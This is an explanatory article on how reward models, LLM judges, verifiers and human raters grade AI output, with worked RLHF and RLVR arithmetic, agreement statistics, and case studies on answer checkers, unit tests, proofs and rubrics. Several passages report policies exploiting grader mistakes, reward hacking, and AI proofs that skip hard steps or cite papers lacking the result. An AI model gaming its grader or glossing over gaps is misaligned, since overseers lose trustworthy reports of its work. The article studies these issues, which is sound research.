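# Where reward models and human raters can reliably grade AI output

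## How AI output is graded and how agreement is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write many answers of varying quality to the same request. Developers grade these answers to train models, by making the kind of answer that earned a high grade more likely, and to compare finished models with one another. A grade may be a number, a pass or fail, or a verdict that one answer is better than another. How informative a grade is depends heavily on the kind of output. Anyone can check the answer to a sum, but a eulogy or a piece of career advice may have no right answer, and a legal memo falls somewhere in between.

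### The four graders

A human rater is a person, lay or expert, who reads and judges outputs. A reward model is a model, usually adapted from a language model, that developers train on such judgments to score new outputs without a human rater. An LLM judge is a language model that takes a prompt containing written grading instructions and one or more outputs, then writes a verdict. A verifier is a procedure that checks an output against a fixed test, such as a reference answer, a proof checker or a set of unit tests (short programs that run code and compare its results with the expected ones).

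These graders are not independent, because reward models learn from human raters, or from LLM judges standing in for them, and LLM judges get much the same instructions as people do. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints one influential judging prompt, in which the judge is told to give a short explanation followed by a verdict for assistant A, assistant B or a tie, and to disregard the order and length of the answers.

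### From prompt to training update

No procedure can settle whether an explanation of a term like "opportunity cost" is clear and complete, so a developer who wants better explanations uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model grades them.

Most of the human work comes before the reward model is trained. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses produces six preference pairs, each consisting of two responses and a label for the better one. Ranking nine produces 36. They trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

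Training then runs in a loop. The policy, which is the model under training, receives the question about opportunity cost and writes a response. The reward model takes in the question and the response and returns a single number, say 1.2. The training program subtracts a penalty if the policy has drifted from its starting point. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote the result as

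R = r − β × log(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting model)

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the size of the penalty. They used a β of 0.05 in their main runs. At that setting, a response that the policy has made 20 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.15 points, which leaves 1.05. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to give scores. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then compares the 1.05 with what the policy usually earns. If the response did better than usual, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make it more likely, and if it did worse, less likely.

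Human judgment enters this loop only through the reward model, and nobody reads the responses. The policy can therefore gain as much from the reward model's mistakes as from its correct scores.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The policy writes out its working and puts the final answer in a marked box. A short program extracts the answer and compares it with 77, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the task is to write a function for Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the function and checks, among other things, that the tenth value is 55. The update works as before, with the policy attempting each problem several times and training shifting it towards the attempts that received a reward of 1. Problems that the policy always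 or never solves give no training signal, so many developers keep only those that the model solves 20% to 80% of the time at the start of training.

Lambert, who was on the team that coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), recalls that they first planned to call it learning from "ground truth". "Verifiable rewards" is more accurate because a unit test can accept any number of different correct programs without anyone writing a reference answer.

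Reward models are also used outside this loop. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test suite for reward models, mentions filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Raters in RLHF mostly say which of two responses is better, yet the reward model has to return a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a hidden strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strengths are exponentials of two scores, r_A and r_B, this becomes

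P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scored response has a 73% chance if the gap is one point and an 88% chance if it is two.

To train the reward model, developers minimise a loss, which for a single preference pair is

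loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

If a reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 1.0, it predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The correction to the two scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't occur, so it is nearly three times as large when the rater chose B (0.73) as when the rater chose A (0.27). Over many verdicts on the same pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, so if 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the best gap between the scores is about one.

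Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, picked out two pairs of summaries from the data of Stiennon and colleagues. On one pair, 22 votes split 11 to 11, and on the other, all 22 went to the same summary. For the even split, the loss is lowest when the reward model gives both summaries the same score. For the unanimous pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. In practice the gap stays finite because the same parameters have to fit every other pair and training usually stops after one pass through the data.

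*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), an early RLHF paper from Anthropic, tested whether score gaps predict choices as the formula implies. Bai and colleagues grouped pairs of responses by score gap and counted how often the crowdworker had picked the higher-scored response. A reward model trained only on helpfulness judgments followed the predicted curve closely, while one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments was slightly under-confident. This is good evidence that the scores predict crowdworkers' choices, at least on text like the training data. It doesn't show whether the crowdworkers chose well.

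The formula also assumes that each response has one strength, the same for every rater, and that disagreement between raters is noise. Under this assumption, an 11 to 11 split means two summaries are equally good, even if half the raters wanted brevity and the other half wanted detail.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent grades of the same output agree. Validity is how well a grade measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Grades can have either property without the other.

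A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so it also repeats its mistakes. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One answer admitted ignorance and suggested a Google search. The other was a fluent explanation that wrongly put the total number of electors at 270 instead of 538, and the number needed to win at 250 instead of 270. The researchers had marked the honest answer as better, but the reward model strongly favoured the fluent one. This was a hard case, because people had written the misleading answer by hand and the reward model had learned only from machine-written text. But crowdworkers made similar mistakes when grading ordinary AI output, often preferring responses with web links that did not work.

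Graders can also use the right standard and still disagree. In their summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that is good by their own judgment, so when they graded summaries themselves, they were using the right standard by definition. They still picked the same summary as each other only 73% of the time. When they discussed a comparison, agreement reached about 95%. Most of the disagreement therefore looks like oversight, where one reader noticed something another missed, although people also just persuade each other in discussion.

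### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement the raters would reach if each gave verdicts at random, but at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows two invented cases in which two raters each pass or fail 100 responses.

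| | Mostly passes | Half passes |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater passes | 90 | 50 |
| Both pass | 82 | 42 |
| Both fail | 2 | 42 |
| Raters differ | 16 | 16 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Gwet's coefficient | 0.80 | 0.68 |

In the left-hand case, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Each rater failed ten responses, but they had only two of these in common. In the right-hand case, chance agreement is 0.50, so the same 84% agreement gives a kappa of (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68.

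Gaps this wide between raw agreement and kappa occur in real data. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small open models judge answers from medical chatbots. One question was whether an answer recommended laboratory tests or a specialist, and almost none did. Two of the judges agreed on 97.58% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.000. The other two pairs of judges had nearly identical raw agreement, 96.22% and 96.24%, but kappas of 0.000 and 0.375. From the percentages alone, all three pairs would look like excellent graders.

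However, when nearly all the responses are good, careful raters pass nearly all of them, and a few disagreements are then enough to make kappa very low. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *From Judgments to Issues*, where two tax-law experts scored text that a language model had extracted from Italian court judgments. Most scores were at or near the top of a five-point scale, and the experts' scores matched exactly on between 64% and 100% of items, depending on the quality being scored. They reported Gwet's AC2, a coefficient that assumes little chance agreement when one verdict dominates, and it never fell below 0.93. In the left-hand case in the table, Gwet's coefficient is 0.80 and kappa is 0.11. Both figures are correct, because the two raters mostly give the same verdict but also mostly fail different responses. The second fact matters more for a grader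 meant to catch rare bad answers, and ten failures per rater are too few to measure how much their failures overlap.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With two raters and a pass-or-fail verdict, it is close to kappa. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing grades, and on a numerical scale it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

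For numerical scores, many studies use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs rather than from the raters or noise. It has several versions, which can give quite different results. Suppose one rater gives three essays 5, 7 and 9, and another gives them 3, 5 and 7. The version of the ICC that measures consistency is 1.0, because both raters rank the essays identically and with the same gaps. The version that measures absolute agreement is 0.67, because the second rater is always two points harsher. This harshness doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to know which essay is best, but it does matter to one who sets a pass mark at 6, because the middle essay would pass with the first rater and fail with the second. Like kappa, the ICC drops when the outputs are all about equally good, since there is then little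 real variation to detect.

Researchers often judge these coefficients against fixed thresholds. For kappa, Liu and colleagues use a minimum of 0.60 and acknowledge that many texts set it at 0.80. Krippendorff recommended an alpha of 0.80, with 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. An ICC above 0.75 is commonly considered good, and one above 0.90 excellent. These thresholds are conventions, and no experiment has shown that grades become trustworthy at 0.60. How much agreement is enough depends on what the grades are for. A single grade that decides whether a patient sees a doctor needs to be far more reliable than one of 60,000 labels in a training set, where random errors partly cancel out. Stiennon and colleagues found that most of their attempts to clean up their labels made the reward model less accurate. Removing low-confidence labels hurt accuracy, and dropping workers with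 poor agreement did not help.

### Agreement in the early RLHF papers

The early papers reported raw agreement on comparisons between two responses, where guessing gives about 50%. They did not all compare the same people.

| Study | Who was compared with whom | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Labelers with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
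| | Labelers with each other | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, general instructions | Training labelers with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| | Held-out labelers with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Bai and colleagues, open-ended dialogue | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |

Labelers agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with each other, but the margins of error overlap, and Stiennon and colleagues kept only labelers who passed a minimum level of agreement with their own judgments. The 77% agreement between labelers and researchers comes from comparisons between summaries by a single small model. Across the whole training set, the researchers put that agreement at about 73%.

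Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select the labelers who produced their training data. The held-out labelers, who produced no training data, did not take the test but agreed with each other more than the screened labelers did.

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the 63% in the last row as agreement among Anthropic's annotators, but Bai and colleagues measured agreement between their crowdworkers and themselves. The fair comparison is with the 77% or 73% between labelers and researchers in the summarisation study, not with the figures from Ouyang and colleagues. The gap is still large, perhaps partly because Bai and colleagues picked crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, let them define "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, and did not filter them by agreement.

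Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to decide. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which treats helpfulness and safety as separate goals, reported that crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they rated the two separately. They agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. The choice of pairs matters even more, so a figure such as 73% reflects the pairs as much as the raters. In the summarisation study, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest.

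These agreement rates are poor by the usual thresholds. With chance at 50%, an agreement of 72% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44, and 63% to about 0.26. Disagreement this large also sets a noise ceiling, a limit on how well even a perfect grader could score against such labels. Yet the labels were good enough to train on. In the 2020 study, the project's own labelers preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. This shows that the model learned what this group liked, but not whether its summaries were better.

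### Five views of what a grade measures

Designers of tests for reward models already have to take a side on that question. Some tests use items with known right answers, and others measure agreement with people's preferences. Malik and colleagues chose items with known answers because they considered preferences too subjective to use as a target. Such choices reflect five views of what a grade measures.

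Some researchers hold that output can be graded reliably only if a procedure can check it, and that any other grade is opinion. Others think experts can also reliably grade professional work, such as a diagnosis or a contract, if they have a good rubric (a written list of criteria, often with points). A third group equates quality with what most people prefer, so that a grade is in effect a vote. A fourth treats disagreement among raters as information about their values and circumstances, which is lost in a single score. The most sceptical researchers think many ratings record no settled preference, because the rater had none before being asked.

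## The view that only checkable output can be graded reliably

One argument for this view is that a policy in training can exploit a grader's mistakes, and a fixed test has fewer of them. Its result is the same whoever runs it and isn't affected by a confident tone or a long answer, while any other grade depends on who is grading. People still have to write the answer key or the tests, but they do so once, in advance, with time to check each other's work.

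### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A sudoku puzzle, for example, may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. However, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Preparing an answer key for a competition problem, or a good set of test cases for a program, can make checking easier.

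Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on.

| Property | Meaning | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Reliability |
| Low noise | The verdict follows the quality of the solution closely | Reliability and validity |
| Fast | Checking a solution takes seconds | Cost |
| Scalable | Many solutions can go through the check at once | Cost |
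| Continuous reward | Solutions to the same problem are easy to rank | How much a policy learns from each grade |

Only objective truth and low noise affect whether a grade is right. A mathematician who spends a week on one proof may grade it better than a program that takes a second. A continuous reward speeds up learning because it distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt, but a pass-or-fail grade can be just as correct.

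As evidence, Wei notes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade had the first four properties he lists, and that AI has solved most of them. He adds that it would be hard for a benchmark without those properties to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about tasks that lack these properties.

The claim that only a procedure can grade reliably goes further than Wei's law, because nothing in his list requires a program. If experts agree on what a good contract looks like, perhaps with the help of a rubric, their grades have objective truth and are merely slow. A program's grades can also be noisy if it tests too little of the quality people care about.

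### How four checkers work

Answer matching compares a final answer with a reference. Suppose the reference is 3/4 and the policy answers 0.75. A crude checker compares the characters and gives a reward of 0 because they differ. A better one parses both answers as mathematical expressions and simplifies the difference between them to 0, so it gives a reward of 1.

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, used unit tests to grade an AI agent's function for cutting text by visible characters. A family emoji, for example, should count as one character, even though a computer stores it as several joined symbols. The human developer who originally did the task had written 26 tests. One checks that cutting "hello" from position 0 to position 3 gives "hel", and others do the same with emoji and with Hindi and Chinese text. The checker runs the agent's code on every test and passes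 it only if all the outputs match. The agent never sees the tests, so it can't just write code that returns the expected outputs.

A formatting constraint is even easier to check. If the prompt asks for at most 50 words and no commas, a short program can count the words and search for a comma. The programmer has to settle a few details, such as whether "well-known" is one word or two, but after that the program checks the format exactly. It doesn't check the content, so fifty words of nonsense without commas would pass.

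Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. The statement that the sum of two even numbers is even looks like this:

`theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b)`

One theorem that Lean can check is that the sum of any two even natural numbers a and b is even. The proof's author writes a as r + r and b as s + s, so a + b is (r + s) + (r + s). Lean expands this into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel tests each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The person running the check also has to confirm that the proof contains no placeholders and adds no assumptions.

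These checkers differ widely in how much of a request they cover. Lean checks every step of a proof, while answer matching checks only the contents of the answer box.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid and fails on almost any other fraction. A checker that grades only the final answer would give this solution full marks, and training a model on that grade would make it more likely to use the method.

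Correct answers reached by bad reasoning matter little to someone who only needs the answer, but they matter a great deal if the aim is a model that reasons well. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Olympiad-level problems, some requiring a short answer and others a proof. Grok 4 got 73.1% of the short-answer problems right, but human experts gave its proofs only 46.7% of the available marks on a basic set and 18.6% on an advanced one. The proof problems were different from the short-answer ones and may have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure how many of the correct answers were lucky. It does show that a model's score on final answers is a poor guide to how well it can justify them.

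Many problems have no final answer to check. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that three leading models had written to recent competition problems, and 78.5% of these were open-ended. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps, marking a step wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

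A model that checks the steps automatically has to follow the argument, which answer matching doesn't require. GPT-5 did this fairly well, with an accuracy of 86.5% when right and wrong steps count equally. Llama 3.3 70B reached 54.3%, barely better than guessing. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker graders marked nearly every step as correct.

### Equivalent answers in different forms

Answer matching also misjudges the answers themselves. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran three rule-based checkers on 750 responses to problems chosen because their answers are hard to match. The answers a checker accepted were correct 96% to 100% of the time. But the strictest checker recognised only 10.1% of the correct answers, and the best one 68.4%. One common reason for missing a correct answer was that it listed several values in a different order from the reference.

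On such problems, then, a pass is strong evidence that an answer is correct, but a fail is only weak evidence of an error. Training on these grades wouldn't reward many wrong answers, but it would penalise correct ones for their form. A reward model for mathematics had the opposite problem at its most lenient setting. It recognised 91.7% of the correct answers, but only 67.7% of the answers it accepted were correct.

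Two benchmarks, both called *VerifyBench*, measure how well automatic graders compare an answer with a reference. The one by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), from Zhejiang University and the company Meituan, covers numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple-choice selections and short pieces of text. They took questions from 41 sources, left out proofs and open-ended prompts, and kept 1,000 questions. Each question has one correct and one incorrect response, so guessing would score 50%. At least two people labeled every response.

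A rule-based checker called math-verify scored 67.0% overall, with 85.6% on numbers but only 51.6% on text. Language models that received the question, the reference answer and the response did much better, and the best of them, gpt-oss-120b, scored 95.9%. Without the reference answer, the accuracy of another model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. The best graders scored 87.9% and GPT-4o scored 72.6%. Since 709 of the responses were wrong, a program that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%, only 1.7 points below GPT-4o. The responses were chosen to be contentious, so these scores are weak evidence of how often graders go wrong in ordinary use.

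The other *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,989 questions at university or competition level in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. One model, QwQ-32B, answered all of them, and experts labelled 45% of the responses correct, with agreement between 0.88 and 0.92. A grader has to know that "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" are the same substance, and that two quantities in different units may be equal.

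Li and colleagues varied whether the grader saw the full response or only the final answer, and whether it could reason at length before its verdict. When it saw the full response and could give only a brief verdict, xVerify-9B-C, a model trained specifically to check answers, was right 91.0% of the time. It was right on 96.3% of the chemistry questions and 83.0% of the mathematics questions, but it accepted only 54.1% of the correct mathematics answers. Across all subjects it accepted 84.8% of correct answers, and about three quarters of its errors were correct answers it rejected. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, accepted 92.0% of the correct mathematics answers but was less accurate overall because it accepted more wrong ones.

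For short answers, this problem looks largely solvable. Luong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the final answers to Olympiad problems and compare them with the references, and its verdicts matched human ones on 98.9% of 800 responses. However, a language model that decides whether two answers mean the same thing is an LLM judge with an answer key. Its high accuracy supports the idea that a known right answer makes grading reliable, but it is also evidence against the idea that reliable grading must avoid judgment.

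### Code that passes its tests

Like answer matching, unit tests can check only what someone thought to test. In August 2025, METR compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all of the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 points. METR staff reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and found none that a project could have merged into its code without further work.

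Only four of those 15 submissions had passed the tests. One of these had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had problems with documentation and formatting. METR estimated that submissions which passed would need another 26 minutes of human work on average. Four is a very small sample, and the tests were never meant to catch most of the faults. The two projects also have stricter standards than most software.

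A larger follow-up dealt with several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The patches were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real software problems with unit tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

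The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. This makes it harder to treat their judgments as the true standard. They were also working without their usual automatic checks. METR allowed for this by dividing the AI's acceptance rate by 68%, so that 34% would count as 50%.

Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Pass rates were on average 24 points higher under the tests than under the maintainers. The maintainers rejected some patches for style and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The tests rarely rejected a valid fix. The maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found one problem where this had happened.

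The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well out of date, and the agents couldn't respond to comments as a human developer would. The exact gap will have changed, but it arose because a test suite covers only part of what a maintainer wants from a patch, and that is still true.

### Proofs in ordinary language

Mathematicians write most proofs for other people to read, in a mixture of prose and symbols. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested how well people and models agree on such proofs. They created 48 solutions by inserting errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and two experts marked them from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that treats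 large differences in marks as worse than small ones, was 0.76.

When given a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model scored below 0.70 against the human marks. Without them, the best model scored 0.53. A model that has neither must solve the problem itself before it can judge another solution.

Grading proofs as pass or fail is easier. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave models 200 Olympiad proofs with reference solutions and counted 6 or 7 points as a pass. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human verdict 85.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, which costs about a hundredth as much to run, agreed 87.5% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Both figures somewhat overstate the models' grading ability, since failing every proof would have produced 71.5% agreement.

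Human graders don't always have an advantage over models in more advanced mathematics. *GTBench* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level graph theory, found that agreement between pairs of experts varied widely and at its lowest was no higher than agreement between experts and a model.

| Study | Proofs and scale | Kappa, expert with expert | Kappa, expert with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ospanov and colleagues | Olympiad, 0 to 7 (weighted kappa) | 0.76 | Below 0.70 with a marking scheme, at most 0.53 without |
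| Grayzel | Olympiad, pass or fail | Not reported | 0.57 to 0.72 with a reference solution |
| *GTBench* | Graduate graph theory | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.48 to 0.64 |

The scales differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. Lower agreement with a model also doesn't always mean the model is wrong. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of 86.7% of students' solutions, while the graduate assistants agreed with a model on 67.3%. When the assistants disagreed with each other, one had often missed an error. When they disagreed with the model, it had often found a real error but penalized it more severely than they did, or had required steps that the course let students skip.

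Automatic graders look more accurate when their scores are averaged over many proofs than they are on single proofs. Luong and colleagues compared their proof grader's average scores for 14 models with the experts' averages, and the correlation was 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. When models sorted individual proofs into four grades, the best was right 54.0% of the time. Part of this drop occurs because the models in the sorting task didn't have the reference solution and marking guidelines that the proof grader had. The rest occurs because errors on single proofs cancel out in an average.

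A grader's average score can also be wrong. In *MathNet* (2026), four models graded Claude Opus 4.5's solutions to 35 problems. Human experts gave the solutions 46.8%, while GPT-4.1 gave them 31.4% and LLaMA-4 gave them 72.2%. The mean of the four graders was 46.0%, close to the experts' score, but a developer who used only one grader could have been off by 25 points. The graders mostly ranked the competing models in the same order as the experts did, so they are safer for comparing models than for measuring how good one is.

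Even experts find research-level AI proofs hard to grade. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. The first round had no formal grading, and the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. For the next round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues recruited about 30 specialists and had two or three of them referee each of 39 AI solutions (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The referees rated solutions on a four-point scale from essentially flawless to rejected. They repeatedly found that the AI systems wrote out the routine parts in great detail but passed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the result.

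The referees often disagreed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test for automatic graders built from these reports. The test excludes one system's error-filled solutions, which leaves 29 or 30, and includes only the 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. They had therefore disagreed on nearly half. These proofs are hard to grade because the results are new and the systems write fluently whether or not they are right, but reliable grading would be most useful for proofs of this kind.

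A correct proof can be badly written. In First Proof's third round, in October 2026, thirty experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the system ProofCouncil passed on correctness for nine of the ten problems but received full marks for exposition on only four. A proof checker could in principle have replaced the experts in scoring correctness, but not in scoring exposition or attribution.

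### What a Lean check settles

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the assumptions, and a referee could add little to that. But the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If someone wanted to show that a quantity never becomes negative and wrote it as a subtraction of natural numbers, Lean would accept a proof at once. The proof would be valid, but the real quantity could still be negative. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem, because any statement follows from them.

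A human reader, or a model standing in for one, has to check that a statement matches its intended meaning, but this is a much smaller job than checking the proof. For example, the human-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, runs to thousands of pages across hundreds of articles. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but the part on one family, the quasithin groups, had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,000 pages.

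The theorem had therefore rested on an incomplete proof for about twenty years. The specialists were right that the theorem holds, but Lean would have rejected the proof until someone supplied the missing part. Referees read closely where a proof looks doubtful and trust the author elsewhere, while a proof checker checks every step. This is a single case, but few proofs have had as much expert attention, so errors in ordinary papers may well be more common. A mathematician relying on a computer-checked proof still has to read its final statement and definitions, but not the steps in between.

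Software problems are harder to specify precisely than mathematical ones, because a bug report may be a few vague sentences, while a theorem usually has a short statement in standard terms. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether models can fix real software problems and prove that their code meets a formal specification. In some versions of the task, the model writes the specification itself, so a grader must decide whether it faithfully describes the problem the user reported.

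Another grader in the same benchmark checks whether the submitted patch behaves like the code the model proved correct, and whether a specification supplied with the task still has its original meaning. Across eleven runs with Claude Opus 4.8, the grader rejected 24 of 4,987 submissions, about 0.5%. The rate may be low because nearly all the submissions were sound, since they had already passed the proof check and other tests, or because the grader is lenient.

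## The view that expert rubrics extend reliable grading to professional work

Few professional tasks come with an answer key, but professionals recognise mistakes. If a doctor tells the parents of a feverish newborn to wait a few days, nearly every other doctor would call it an error. The same goes for a lawyer who puts creditors in the wrong order, or an analyst whose balance sheet doesn't balance. On this view, much of the quality of professional work consists of meeting requirements like these. Experts can write them as a rubric, and a language model can check them one at a time, even if nobody would trust it to judge the work as a whole.

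Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, treat checkable output as the simplest case of rubric grading. A maths problem with a known answer needs only one criterion, that the answer matches the reference. A medical question may need a dozen criteria, some of which take judgment to apply, but the procedure is otherwise the same. It works only if the grading model applies each criterion as an expert would and the criteria cover most of what matters, because anything they leave out has no effect on the score.

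### From criteria to a score

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks whether to wait until Monday to see a doctor. A physician writes four criteria for grading the AI's response and gives each one points based on its importance. The last criterion describes a mistake, so it carries negative points. An LLM judge then reads the question, the response and the criteria, and decides whether the response meets each criterion.

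| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a doctor must examine the baby today | +10 | Met | Met |
| Lists warning signs that call for an ambulance | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Explains why fever is more dangerous at this age | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests giving the baby aspirin | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Total | | 8 | 14 |
| Score | | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The positive points add up to 20, the highest possible total, so response A scores 8/20 and response B 14/20. Without the last criterion, response A would have won by 16 points to 14. With a penalty of 2 points instead of 8, the two would have tied. Physicians who agree on all four criteria could therefore still disagree about which response is better.

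*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that awards points for every listed mistake a response avoids and divides by the sum of all the points, ignoring minus signs. Response A would score 16/28, or 0.57, and response B 22/28, or 0.79. An empty response would score 0.29 instead of 0. Both formulas rank responses to the same question in the same order, because the variant only adds a constant to the total and changes the divisor.

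The wording of the criteria matters as much as the arithmetic. For *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions, legal experts wrote criteria that each test a single requirement and can be answered yes or no from the response alone. One question concerns a car that secures three debts: a registered mortgage, a later pledge and an unpaid repair bill. The example response put the three creditors in the right order and earned 26 points for it, but earned nothing on three criteria about citing particular articles of the Civil Code. The missing citations would matter to a lawyer checking the answer but not to a client who only wants to know who gets paid first.

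### HealthBench and the check against physicians

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, which applies rubric scoring to 5,000 conversations about health. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version of the test, OpenAI developed the benchmark with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and medical experts wrote more than 48,000 criteria for it. Each conversation is scored against its own list of criteria. A smaller version covers only 34 important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed.

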